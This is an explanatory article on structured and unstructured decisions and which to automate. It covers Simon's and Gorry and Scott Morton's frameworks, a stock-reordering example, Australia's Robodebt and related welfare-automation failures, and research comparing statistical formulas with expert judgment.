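# Structured and unstructured decisions: which to automate and which to leave to people

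## Where the distinction comes from

Management researchers place decisions on a scale from structured to unstructured, according to how far they follow a known procedure. A structured decision has a definite procedure for finding the problem, producing the options and choosing among them, as when a firm reorders a spare part whenever stock falls to a set level. An unstructured decision has no such procedure, so whoever makes it must rely on general judgment, as a board does when it considers buying another company. Many decisions are semi-structured, with a procedure for some of these phases but not others.

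The distinction dates from the first decades of business computing, when firms were working out which tasks to give to their new computers. It led to the rule of thumb that machines should handle structured decisions and people should handle unstructured ones. Early writers on the subject held a similar view, but with important qualifications.

### Simon's two kinds of decision

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drew the distinction in his 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*, where he called the two kinds of decisions programmed and nonprogrammed. Decisions are programmed to the extent that they are "repetitive and routine" and that "a definite procedure has been worked out for handling them", so that nobody has to work each one out from scratch. They are nonprogrammed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and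 consequential". Simon wrote that a ready method may be missing because the problem has never come up before, because its nature is elusive or complex, or because it is so important that it deserves its own treatment.

Simon used the phrase "to the extent that" because he saw programmed and nonprogrammed decisions as opposite ends of a continuum with no sharp boundary. His third reason for calling a decision nonprogrammed, its importance, differs from the other two because it doesn't depend on whether a procedure exists. A company may have a good pricing formula and still want its directors to spend a day debating the price of its main product.

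Simon also split decision-making into three phases. Intelligence, a word he borrowed from the military, means searching the surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. Design means inventing and analysing possible courses of action. Choice means selecting one of them. The phases match three questions that the philosopher John Dewey had asked in 1910: what is the problem, what are the alternatives, and which alternative is best? The phases generally come in that order, but any of them can contain smaller decisions. For example, someone designing options may find they need more intelligence, and that search is a small decision with its own phases.

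### From "programmed" to "structured"

The terms "structured" and "unstructured" come from *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971), a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gorry and Scott Morton preferred "structured" to "programmed" because their terms "imply less dependence on the computer" and describe the character of the problem-solving. "Programmed" suggests that a computer program already makes the decision, but a clerk can make a structured decision by following a rulebook.

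Gorry and Scott Morton wanted to explain why, in their view, very few of the computer systems that firms had installed since about 1955 had changed how managers made decisions. They applied Simon's phases to the question of structure. A problem is fully structured only if someone can write down rules for all three phases: finding the problem, designing solutions and selecting the best. If one or two phases lack such rules, the problem is semi-structured, and the sensible division of labour depends on which phases those are. When a problem is hard to find but easy to solve once found, they suggested that a person and a machine search for it together and that the machine do the rest. If no phase has rules, a computer can only supply data and useful ways of displaying it.

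A bank can have an exact formula for restructuring a loan but no reliable way of noticing that a borrower is in trouble. The decision is then not fully structured, even though the final calculation is, because the intelligence phase still depends on somebody's judgment.

*A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) collects several later accounts of structure. One rates the activities within each phase separately instead of rating the task as a whole. Another draws on decision theory and calls a situation unstructured to the extent that its objectives are unclear or in conflict, its possible actions are hard to determine and their effects are uncertain. Adding objectives is useful because the choice phase can be unstructured even when everyone agrees on the facts and the options, if the standard is too vague for people to tell whether a decision was correct.

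Gorry and Scott Morton combined Simon's distinction with one from the management scholar Robert Anthony, who in 1965 had sorted managerial work by purpose. Strategic planning sets an organisation's objectives and the policies for pursuing them. Management control makes sure the organisation uses its resources effectively and efficiently to meet those objectives. Operational control makes sure people carry out specific tasks. Together, the two distinctions give a table of six cells, shown here with some of the paper's examples.

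| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Reordering stock; handling a customer's order | Comparing costs with the budget; short-term forecasting | Mix of tankers in an oil company's fleet; factory location |
| **Unstructured** | Scheduling jobs on machines; managing a project's costs and timing | Preparing the budget; sales and production planning | Mergers and acquisitions; new products |

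A decision's structure does not depend on the seniority of the person who makes it. Top management decides the mix of tankers in an oil fleet, yet Gorry and Scott Morton placed that decision in the structured row because the economics of large ships, small ships and pipelines largely determine the answer and can be simulated. Assigning jobs to machines is a shop-floor decision, but they knew of no good automatic method for it. They stressed that the boundaries between cells were fuzzy, and the placements rest on their own judgment of business practice around 1970. They complained that nearly all computing effort had gone into the top left cell, while the decisions managers cared about were mostly in the bottom row.

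### Reordering stock, worked through

The paper's standard example of a fully structured decision is simple stock control. A firm has to decide how much to order and when, and it knows its demand, delivery times and costs fairly accurately.

Ordering in large batches saves on the fixed cost of placing orders but fills the warehouse. Small batches do the reverse. Let D be the number of units the firm needs in a year, K the cost of placing one order, h the cost of holding one unit in stock for a year, and Q the size of each order. The firm places D/Q orders a year, which cost KD/Q. If stock runs down evenly from Q to zero between deliveries, the average holding is Q/2, which costs hQ/2. The total to minimise is therefore

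KD/Q + hQ/2

and setting its derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

Q = √(2DK/h).

In 1913, Ford W. Harris worked out the economic order quantity, the order size that minimizes the combined cost of ordering and holding stock. If a firm needs 10,000 units a year, each order costs 50 and holding a unit for a year costs 4, then Q = √(2 × 10,000 × 50 / 4) = √250,000 = 500. The firm orders 20 times a year, at a cost of 1,000, and holds 250 units on average, at a cost of another 1,000. Small mistakes add little to the total, since a manager who ordered 600 at a time would pay about 2,033 a year instead of 2,000, less than 2% more.

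Deciding when to order is even simpler. If the firm sells 40 units a day and a delivery takes five days, it must order by the time stock falls to 40 × 5 = 200 units, called the reorder point, or it will run out before the goods arrive.

All three of Simon's phases now have a rule. The intelligence phase is a check on whether stock has fallen to 200. In the design phase, the formula produces an order of 500. The choice phase is automatic because the formula gives only one answer. Nobody needs to look at the case, so the decision is fully automated.

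The tidiness depends on the assumptions set out in *EOQ Model*, a set of engineering lecture slides (Bricker, 2003). Demand and the time from order to delivery are constant and known, each delivery enters stock all at once, shortages never occur, and the supplier offers no quantity discount. Firms usually cope with modest departures from these assumptions by holding safety stock, which raises the reorder point above 200. A large departure, such as a sudden collapse in demand, is harder to handle because the three rules include no check for one.

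### A line that moves

Reordering was not always a structured decision. According to Gorry and Scott Morton, most organisations had once left it to a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971 the formula did better on average, for standard items, than most people. This led to their most influential claim, that the line between structured and unstructured decisions is "moving down over time". As people come to understand a decision better, they can write rules for more of it and automate those parts. Studying how managers make an unstructured decision speeds this up because it helps people find rules. They did not expect managers to run out of work, since for every problem solved "there are ten to turn our attention to".

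"A Framework for Management Information Systems" (1971) includes only one worked example of a decision moving from unstructured to structured, inventory reordering, and gives no figures for it. Harris's formula for order quantities was already 58 years old by then, so better mathematics cannot fully explain the change. Cheap and accurate stock records probably mattered at least as much.

Machines now have more than formulas to work with. A machine can decide in three broad ways, and stock control has room for all of them:

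- It can apply written rules, such as "order 500 when stock reaches 200".
- It can use statistical prediction, estimating next month's demand from past sales and ordering to suit.
- It can use a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers instructions in ordinary language, and which can take in a product description or a calendar date as well as the sales figures.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a formula, a language model and a combination of the two in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, using 1,320 reordering problems, 600 of them built from real sales data. They made the problems deliberately difficult, with demand that jumped, drifted or followed the seasons and, in some cases, orders that went missing. Their formula, a modern one related to the formula above, estimated the average and spread of demand from past sales, then set a target stock level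 that also allowed for delivery time and the relative cost of having too much or too little. On a normalised profit score, where higher is better, the formula alone reached 0.445 and a language model alone (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reached 0.494. A language model that received the formula's recommendation and could depart from it reached 0.538.

The language model detected shifts in demand, accounted for swimwear selling in summer and identified orders that had never arrived. But it failed to track stock already on the way and sometimes treated random noise as a real change. The formula did better where delivery times were long and fixed. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept their formula simple and acknowledge that better statistics could close some of the gap, so the result does not show that a language model beats the best available forecasting.

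People still added something. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, those who saw the combined advice and then placed the order themselves scored 0.534, against 0.482 for the same system with nobody involved. (The classroom used only three of the problems, so these scores do not compare directly with the earlier ones.)

Reordering stock, the textbook example of a structured decision, is therefore less clear-cut than it seemed in 1971. How structured it is depends on the item and the season. Reordering a standard part with steady sales is still structured, but reordering swimwear from a supplier who loses shipments is semi-structured at best, because there is no complete set of rules for the intelligence phase, noticing that something has changed.

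### Structure depends on the solver

Simon himself came to doubt that there was a line at all. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, took up the claim that some problems are too ill-structured for artificial intelligence. He began with the conditions people usually set for a well-structured problem, and found six:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
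2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider on the way.
3. It can represent the moves between those states, including moves it might consider that turn out to be illegal.
4. It can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's picture of what its actions do is completely accurate.
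6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The sixth condition does the most to blur the distinction, because what counts as practicable depends on the power of the solver. The same problem can therefore be well-structured for one solver and ill-structured for another. Chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and, in principle, a best move in every position, but no player, human or machine, can search the whole game. A chess program instead gives each position an approximate score and has to recalculate whenever the opponent does something it did not predict. Simon concluded that chess is well-structured over a single move but ill-structured over a whole game.

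Designing a house seems to be at the other end of the scale, because the architect starts with a budget and a few of the client's wishes but no definite test of success. Yet the architect breaks the job into pieces, and some of these are well-structured problems, such as designing a heating system that must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside. The danger is that a solution to one piece may interfere with another, or that the architect may forget a requirement that an earlier stage had met.

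Simon wrote that it is only a slight exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver. One objection is that the real thinking must then happen during the formalising, and the machine does only clerical work afterwards. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that if this were right, a person given a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem, because the formalising would already be done when they reached the second. Simon did concede that much of the effort in solving problems goes into structuring them.

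*SabreAgent* (2026) describes a stock-control system that divides the work at this point. A language model helps design the ordering policy, then ordinary forecasting and optimisation place each order without using the model. By contrast, nine of the ten published methods on the same benchmark use a language model in every period.

Others applied the relative view to management. According to Ginzberg and Stohr's *Decision Support Systems* (1982), Moore and Chang argued in 1980 that a problem is structured or unstructured only with respect to a particular decision maker or group. A loan application that baffles a trainee may be routine for an officer with twenty years in the job, even if the officer could not write the routine down. Whether a decision is unstructured therefore depends on who or what has to make it, and when.

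### Whether a machine can decide, and whether it should

The discussion so far is about whether a machine can make a decision well. Whether people should let it is a separate question, but the early literature tended to treat the two as one. Gorry and Scott Morton went straight from the first to the second when they said that once people understand a decision well enough, they can let the system take care of it. Ginzberg and Stohr were more careful. They defined a decision support system, a computer system that helps a person decide, as one for situations where full automation is "not possible or not desirable". "Not desirable" covers cases where a machine could make the decision but people still have reason not to let it.

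Whether a machine decides better than people is a separate question from whether it should make the decision. People may object in principle to a machine that decides better on average, for instance because they believe that only a person should make some judgments about another person. A machine that does slightly worse than an expert may still be the right choice for ten thousand small orders a year, because the expert's time costs more than the errors.

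Evidence about performance can settle the first question but only part of the second. The difference between the two questions hardly matters in stock control, because the firm that chooses the formula also pays for a bad order. It matters much more when a machine refuses someone a licence, because that person bears the consequences of a procedure that somebody else chose.

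## Deciding by written rules, and how it fails

A program that decides by written rules applies conditions and calculations that people have set out in full beforehand. Governments rely on such programs to pay benefits because social security law already consists largely of conditions and rates, which a computer can apply to millions of people. But somebody first has to turn the law into a program, and a mistake at that stage can affect everyone whose case the program handles.

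### From a rule to a program

A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$150 in that fortnight. Turning this rule into a working program takes six steps.

1. Someone reads the law and settles what the program has to work out, here how much the person earned in one particular fortnight. It is easy to slip into a similar question with a handier answer, such as how much the person earned in the year. It is also easy to overlook a word that leaves the outcome open, such as "may" instead of "must".
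2. Someone defines each input. "Earnings" could mean pay before or after tax, and it could count from the day of the work or the day the money arrives. An employer's pay period may also straddle two of the agency's fortnights. If the program's definition differs from the law's, the result can be wrong even when the arithmetic is perfect.
3. Someone finds a source of data for each input. Payslips show fortnightly pay, but a person has to collect them. Tax records are already on a computer, but they may hold only a total for the year. The temptation is to use the data the agency has in place of the data it needs.
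4. A programmer codes the conditions. If E is the fortnight's earnings, the payment is 500 when E is 150 or less, and otherwise 500 − 0.5 × (E − 150), but never below zero. The programmer might forget the floor of zero, or count one employer twice because its name appears in two spellings.
5. Testers feed in cases with known answers. Earnings of 0 and of 150 should both give 500, earnings of 1,000 should give 75, and earnings of 1,150 or more should give nothing. If testers take the answers from a specification that misstates the law, a wrong program will pass every test.
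6. Someone updates the program when the rule changes. If parliament raises the A$150 threshold, this means changing one number. If parliament changes who decides, or on what grounds, the whole process may need a new design, and the people drafting the law may not know how the program works.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies. Its report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) repeats earlier advice that agencies should start testing from the legislation and test again after every modification. Agencies often test instead against their business rules, their own written instructions for how the system should behave. This testing cannot catch a mistake in the rules themselves.

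### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. After a change of government, a royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). A law blog, barnoldlaw, reprinted the report's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

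Part of the scheme was old. For years Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest gaps and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the gap, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The computer helped with what Simon called the intelligence phase by finding suspicious cases, and people did the rest of the work.

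Robodebt automated the rest. The department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. For each case the system compared the two income figures, and the recipient had to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period of employment. If the average was more than the recipient could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, the system treated the recipient as overpaid and raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty. The department then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or used debt collectors.

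The Robodebt system had some rules for different circumstances, but no officer had to look at the case. The commission described it as a set of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

### A false debt, worked through

Australian law set each payment by what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The Royal Commission explained that this was because the payments were meant to support people in the periods when they needed it. The tax office's figures did not show fortnightly earnings. Employers did not even have to report which part of the year somebody had worked, so the "period of employment" was often recorded as the whole financial year.

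Suppose someone works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on the invented benefit, earning nothing. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$500 |
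| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | No claim made | A$75 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

The person declared all their income correctly and owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to 13 × 425 = A$5,525, and the 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,077.50.

Deanna Amato, who brought one of the court cases that ended the scheme, had a very similar year. Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy blog, quotes her evidence that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year and that the system had averaged her pay over all twelve.

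Better dates from employers would not have solved the problem. Someone who is on the benefit for two fortnights and earns A$2,000 in the first and nothing in the second correctly receives nothing and then A$500. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, which creates a false overpayment of A$425 for the second. The calculation is reliable only when pay is the same every fortnight and the dates match exactly. In 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that without evidence of both, averaged income could not show that a debt existed. Such evidence would rarely have been available. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed the government's own data and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income from them, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains.

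Human Services had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their real pay, which the calculation alone could not show. Robodebt averaged income without this check.

### How the burden of proof shifted

Under the old reviews, officers had to establish that a debt existed, and they could use legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had said to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former employer to learn that they had been on benefits.

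The scheme also treated a failure to reply as if it were evidence. The department wrote to former recipients at whatever postal or online address it still held, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Replying could be just as risky, because people who confirmed that the annual total was right, which it often was, got no warning that the system would average it. By 27 January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

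The Royal Commission also found ordinary software faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. The department launched the full online system without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the screens on users. Even with all of this fixed, the scheme would still have produced false debts, because the error lay in the first and third steps, the choice of question and the choice of data.

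In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found serious corrupt conduct in both cases and cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

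So Robodebt was partly a failure of honesty, and better programming practice alone would not have prevented it. Outside checks also failed. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined the business rules and reported that they accurately captured the requirements of the law. Tribunal members who reviewed benefit decisions set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them, but Human Services corrected those cases and otherwise carried on as before.

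### What it cost

Two recipients' cases in the Federal Court finally changed the government's position. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel unpaid debts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully asserted debts totalling at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people.

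The government had hoped to save A$4.7 billion. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run. Recipients received about A$112 million from a class action settlement in 2022, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. In that judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The harm went beyond money. Families received debt notices at Christmas, and by early 2017 the press had reported a young man's suicide. The Robodebt Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including that agencies publish the business rules behind automated decisions.

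Robodebt had a rule for each of Simon's three phases: a data match found the cases, dividing a year's income by 26 set the size of the debt, and the demand followed unless the recipient could disprove it. This looked as structured as reordering stock, but a formula makes a decision structured only if it calculates the quantity the decision depends on. The stock formula calculates the quantity the firm needs to know, while Robodebt's averaging calculated one on which the law did not depend.

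Part of the decision was structured, since anyone with a payslip for every fortnight could calculate the right benefit. But there was no set procedure for finding out what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight years earlier. That took investigation, which the scheme's designers had removed to save money.

### When the law changes and the program does not

A program that correctly applies the law can become unlawful even if nobody changes the program. This happened in the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that Australia introduced in 2018 to make unemployed people look for work. Recipients must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. If they repeatedly fail to do so, they get demerits, then lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and finally have their payments cancelled, after which they must wait four weeks and apply again.

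Before a payment was cancelled, an official at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment. Until 2022 this matched the law, which said the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment in those circumstances, so there was nothing left to decide once the official had judged the excuse.

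In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may". Officials now had discretion, meaning they could choose between several lawful outcomes. They had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when there was no reasonable excuse, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. But nobody changed the system, which kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, and officials did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate either. By July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments in this way. Another 45 had theirs cancelled automatically after the pause, under a related provision.

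Gorry and Scott Morton expected decisions to become more structured as people understood them better. Here parliament made a decision less structured by changing one word. An official judged the excuse in every one of these cancellations, but nobody judged whether to cancel.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the failure to a series of assumptions. The employment department's policy staff assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment, which was never designed to support automated decisions. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and described a meeting as "critically important", but then accepted the department's view that existing processes would stay the same.

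Routine checks did not reveal the problem. The department tested whether the software followed the business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the Act. Services Australia assumed in its quality checks that the automation was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations. It later accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

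One simple remedy would be for the program to stop after the official rejects the excuse and wait for a second decision on whether to cancel. The Ombudsman's guidance goes further and tells agencies to get independent legal advice before automating any discretion, because the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise it.

### An error that lasted twelve years

Australia's age pension shows that a system can have faults even when the question is right and the agency already has the data. The pension goes to 2.67 million people, at a rate that depends on their income and assets. In January 2026 the Australian National Audit Office, which examines government spending, described a fault in the system that calculates the payments.

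The fault probably began in June 2010, when a software release automated the transfer of some people from other benefits to the age pension. For certain people, the program left out their superannuation (Australian retirement savings), although the agency already had the details. That made them look poorer than they were. An incident came to light in May 2019 and Services Australia released a fix that December, but the problem came back. The agency formally identified the cause in April 2021 and fixed it in December 2022.

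The error affected 175,032 pensioners. Services Australia waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million, an average of about A$750 each. In its own review, the agency blamed the error on insufficient regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. It also found that it had trained staff to trust the system's calculations and given them little practice in checking the results by hand.

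The agency relied mainly on complaints and staff reports to find faults like this. This works poorly for overpayments, because a pensioner who gets slightly too much may never notice and has little reason to complain. The regular accuracy reviews, which recheck a sample of pensioners, missed the error for twelve years.

The Audit Office also estimated that the government paid A$5 billion of age pension incorrectly in the three years to June 2024, with A$3.67 billion in overpayments and A$1.33 billion in underpayments. Almost 75% of the total came from assets that people had failed to declare or had declared incorrectly, according to Accounting Times' *Services Australia blundered 5 billion in pension payments in 3 years* (2026). Services Australia relied mainly on what applicants said about their finances and did not make full use of other records, so a program could apply the means test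 correctly to false information and still pay the wrong amount.

### What well-specified rules do well

These failures are a poor argument for going back to calculating pensions by hand. The age pension involves roughly 69 million fortnightly payments a year, and officials estimate that 96.97% of the money was paid correctly over the three years. About 30% of the pensioners sampled received the wrong amount, so most of the errors must have been small compared with the payment. The Australian National Audit Office also found problems in the work done by people. When checked, officers' completed work fell short of the agency's 95% target for correctness. New claims took an average of 48 days, which the auditors put down to complex procedures and too few staff.

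Services Australia estimated the potential overpayment from the superannuation fault at A$37 million over twelve years, less than 1% of the A$5 billion in payment errors over three years. That comparison somewhat favors the software, because the accuracy reviews missed this fault and might have missed others. None of these figures compare a program with an officer on the same claims, so they are only indirect evidence that automation is more accurate.

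The gain in speed is easier to see, even in Robodebt. At full scale the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. That capacity would have been useful if the tax office had held each person's pay by the fortnight, with dates that matched the benefit periods. The program could then have compared earnings for the same periods and left officers to deal with disputed records.

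A program's consistency also makes its mistakes easier to undo. The same fault affects every case of the same kind, so once Services Australia understood the superannuation error, it could search its records for the affected pensioners and waive their debts together. If officers had made their own mistakes in thousands of files, someone would have had to reopen each file to find them.

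## Deciding by statistical prediction

Lenders, judges and university admissions staff make some decisions thousands of times and later learn the results of many of them, but could not write down a complete rule for making them. A program can still make such a decision if someone reframes it as a prediction. The program uses past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, then acts one way if the estimate is above a set level and another way if it is below.

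### Building a prediction

A lender that wants to automate small loans has to choose a target, the outcome the program will predict, such as whether a borrower defaults within two years. It also has to choose the inputs, facts it knows on the day someone applies, such as income, debts and missed payments. The training cases are old loans for which the lender knows both the inputs and the outcome. If 60 of 300 past borrowers with heavy debts and two missed payments defaulted, the program gives a new applicant with the same record a 20% risk of default. The lender uses a threshold to turn that risk into a decision. If it refuses everyone above 10%, it refuses this applicant.

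Most combinations of inputs are too rare to count like this. Programs therefore often give each input a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here each x is an input and each w is its weight. Statisticians call this a linear model, and they usually use regression to find the weights that best fit the training cases. Newer machine-learning methods can also find combinations of inputs that matter, such as debts that are dangerous only for people with irregular pay.

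In statistical prediction, people choose the target, the inputs, the training cases and the threshold, although nobody writes the rule for refusing an applicant. A badly chosen target can do the same kind of damage as Robodebt's income averaging.

The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Thresholds also complicate comparisons between machines and people. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared such rules with doctors' judgment and attributed the differences mainly to different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. A doctor who sends more patients for tests will miss fewer illnesses and raise more false alarms, without being any better at telling the sick from the healthy.

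### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* collected the early studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. He counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict one was about relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

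In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the oldest comparison they knew of between statistical prediction and human judgment, from 1928. For each of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many pointed towards success and how many towards failure. The tally's predictions of success were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also set aside doubtful cases, while the tally gave a prediction for every man.

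Another early study tested whether extra information helps the expert. In 1939 a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students by putting their high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with actual grades and the equation's 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl called this a tie in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later counted the men's result as a significant win for the equation. The earlier reading seems safer because the sample included only 73 men.

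Meehl was careful about how far to generalise. Nearly all the studies he reviewed predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness. He also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

Grove and Meehl later summarised a broader meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including diagnosis, job performance, violence and bankruptcy. In every study the expert had at least as much information as the formula, and in most the expert had more. Grove and Meehl counted a win only when the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The eight studies that experts won had nothing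 obvious in common, and training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with formulas.

Formulas predicted more accurately than people in slightly less than half of the studies. Grove and Meehl argued that ties should usually count in the formula's favor too, because formulas cost less. Lower cost is a reason to use a formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula predicts better.

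### Why crude formulas work

A formula can predict well even if its weights are not carefully chosen, as the American psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He looked at 111 psychology students whom the University of Oregon had admitted to graduate study and whom professors later rated on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's original opinions correlated 0.19 with those ratings. A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. Putting the three inputs on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48.

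The comparison is a little unfair to the committee. Its correlation comes from only 23 of the students, because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years. The committee had also chosen all of these students, so its ratings of them varied less than its ratings of all applicants, which tends to lower a correlation.

The Oregon result was one of five that Dawes compared. In the table, the "model of the judge" is a formula fitted to the judge's own predictions and used in the judge's place. The random formulas had weights of random size, but each weight had the sensible sign, positive or negative.

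| What people predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Invented values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

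A formula fitted to a judge's decisions predicts better than the judge in every row. Earlier researchers explained this by saying that the formula captures the judge's policy and leaves out the inconsistency, since a judge may treat the same file differently when tired. But formulas with random weights did about as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from adding up sensible inputs the same way every time.

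Different weights often give similar answers. Suppose X and Y are unrelated inputs on the same scale, and one formula is X + 2Y while the other is 2X + Y. The correlation between the two scores is (1×2 + 2×1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8, even though the formulas disagree about which input matters more. Adding several weak inputs also produces a stronger prediction than any one of them. If M inputs each correlate r with the outcome and c with one another, their equally weighted sum has a correlation of

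Mr / √(M + M(M − 1)c)

with the outcome. Three inputs with r = 0.3 and c = 0.2 give 0.9/√4.2, or about 0.44.

Regression needs enough cases to find better weights than equal ones. Dawes put the minimum at 15 or 20 cases per input. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 861 patients and 11 inputs, regression easily beat equal weights. Equal weights did better in the studies of grades, which had 90 students and 10 inputs. Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights generally did best across their larger collection of studies.

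Statistical prediction still needs experts. Dawes thought people were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found into a prediction. In one study he described, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

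Adding inputs can bring little benefit. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms, discusses COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. COMPAS draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables, yet predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### The New York bail study

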